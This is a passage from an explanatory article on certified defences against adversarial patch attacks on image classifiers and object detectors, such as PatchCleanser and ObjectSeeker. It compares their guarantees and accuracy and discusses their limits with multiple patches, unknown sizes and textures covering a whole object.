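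This arrangement avoids most of the usual loss of clean accuracy. Certified classifiers of the time missed many objects, but when the adapted classifier misses one on a clean image, the system still outputs the ordinary detector's box. Wrongly reporting an object could cause a false alarm, so Xiang and Mittal tuned the classifier so that most of its errors were missed objects. Clean performance fell by less than 1% on Pascal VOC, COCO and KITTI.

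The system is guaranteed either to detect part of a certified object or to raise an alert, whether the patch is on the object, near it or far away. A box over part of a pedestrian therefore satisfies the guarantee, even if the class label is wrong. Xiang and Mittal argue that a car can still stop for an object it has misclassified. Traffic signs are an exception because the label determines what the car should do, so they suggest passing the detected region to a certified classifier.

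An alert is also much less useful than a correct detection, because it warns that something may be wrong but doesn't supply the missing box. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the system can trigger alerts deliberately, and a car without a human driver has nobody to take over. *PatchCleanser* makes this objection to Minority Reports, an earlier defence for classifiers that can only raise alerts. Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet photographs, but at a clean accuracy of about 84%, it and PatchCleanser each certified around 60%. PatchCleanser's certificates are more useful because they guarantee the correct label.

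Guarantees based on alerts can also leave the remaining images poorly protected. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tested several such defences with actual patches. In one comparison, its own method succeeded against 94% of attacks, another method against 67.2%, and PatchGuard++, an alert-based successor to PatchGuard, against only 6.4% to 49.4%.

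*ObjectSeeker* (2022) certifies the detection itself, again only against hiding attacks. It draws horizontal and vertical lines across the image, masks everything on one side of each line, and runs an ordinary detector on every masked image. If a patch is on a pedestrian's left side, for example, one mask may remove the patch and leave enough of the right side for the detector to find the person. The same object often appears in several masked images, so a final step removes duplicate boxes in a way that preserves the guarantee.

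Because the masks cover whole sides of the image, the same set can remove patches of many sizes and shapes. The defender doesn't have to choose a patch size when building the masks, but still has to check during certification which patches leave enough of each object visible.

### Beyond one patch of a known size

A proof for one patch does not apply to two. PatchCleanser can handle two by using pairs of masks in each round, but certification then has to check combinations of four masks, and the 36 masks in the earlier example give 58,905 sets of four different masks. In a test on 500 ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy was 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the image and 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each.

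Shape matters for the same reason, since a long, thin strip may have the same area as a square but stick out of every square mask. *PatchCleanser* shows that masks of six rectangular shapes are enough to cover every rectangle with up to 1% of the pixels. Allowing for all these rectangles reduced certified accuracy from 68.2% for squares to 49.8%. Chiang and colleagues tested networks trained on square patches against 25-pixel patches of different shapes on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy was 30.3% for squares, 29.0% for lines and 25.1% for the worst rectangles.

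If the defender underestimates the patch's size, the guarantee no longer applies. Overestimating it preserves the guarantee but lowers certified accuracy. Preparing for a 64-pixel patch instead of a 32-pixel one reduces PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 62.1% to 46.1%, even if every real patch is small. For a patch 112 pixels wide, a quarter of the image's area, certified accuracy is 20.5%.

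A moving camera makes it harder to choose which patch size the guarantee should cover. If a sticker is 32 pixels wide at ten metres and 64 at five, a guarantee for 32 pixels holds at ten metres but not at five. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) raises a similar objection to strip voting in medical imaging, where artefacts may be irregular, overlap or appear in several places.

The proofs also assume that everything outside the patch stays the same. A bright sticker that makes the camera change its exposure would alter the whole image and violate that assumption. The guarantee also doesn't cover faint noise spread over the whole image. Levine and Feizi tested strip voting against such noise and found it somewhat less accurate than an undefended network.

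Patterns that cover a whole garment or vehicle are the hardest case. As with SAC, masking the whole pattern removes most of the object, so PatchCleanser would have to rely mainly on the surroundings. ObjectSeeker has the same difficulty, because removing any half of the image that contains all the clothing usually removes most of the wearer too.

Better masks can't fully extend these certificates to textures that cover a whole object, because the certificates have to hold for any picture the attacker puts inside the region. If the region covers an entire stop sign, the attacker could turn it into a perfect speed-limit sign, and "stop" would no longer be the right answer. A useful guarantee against full-object textures would need to restrict the pattern as well as its size, for example to patterns that leave the sign's lettering readable or the person's outline visible.
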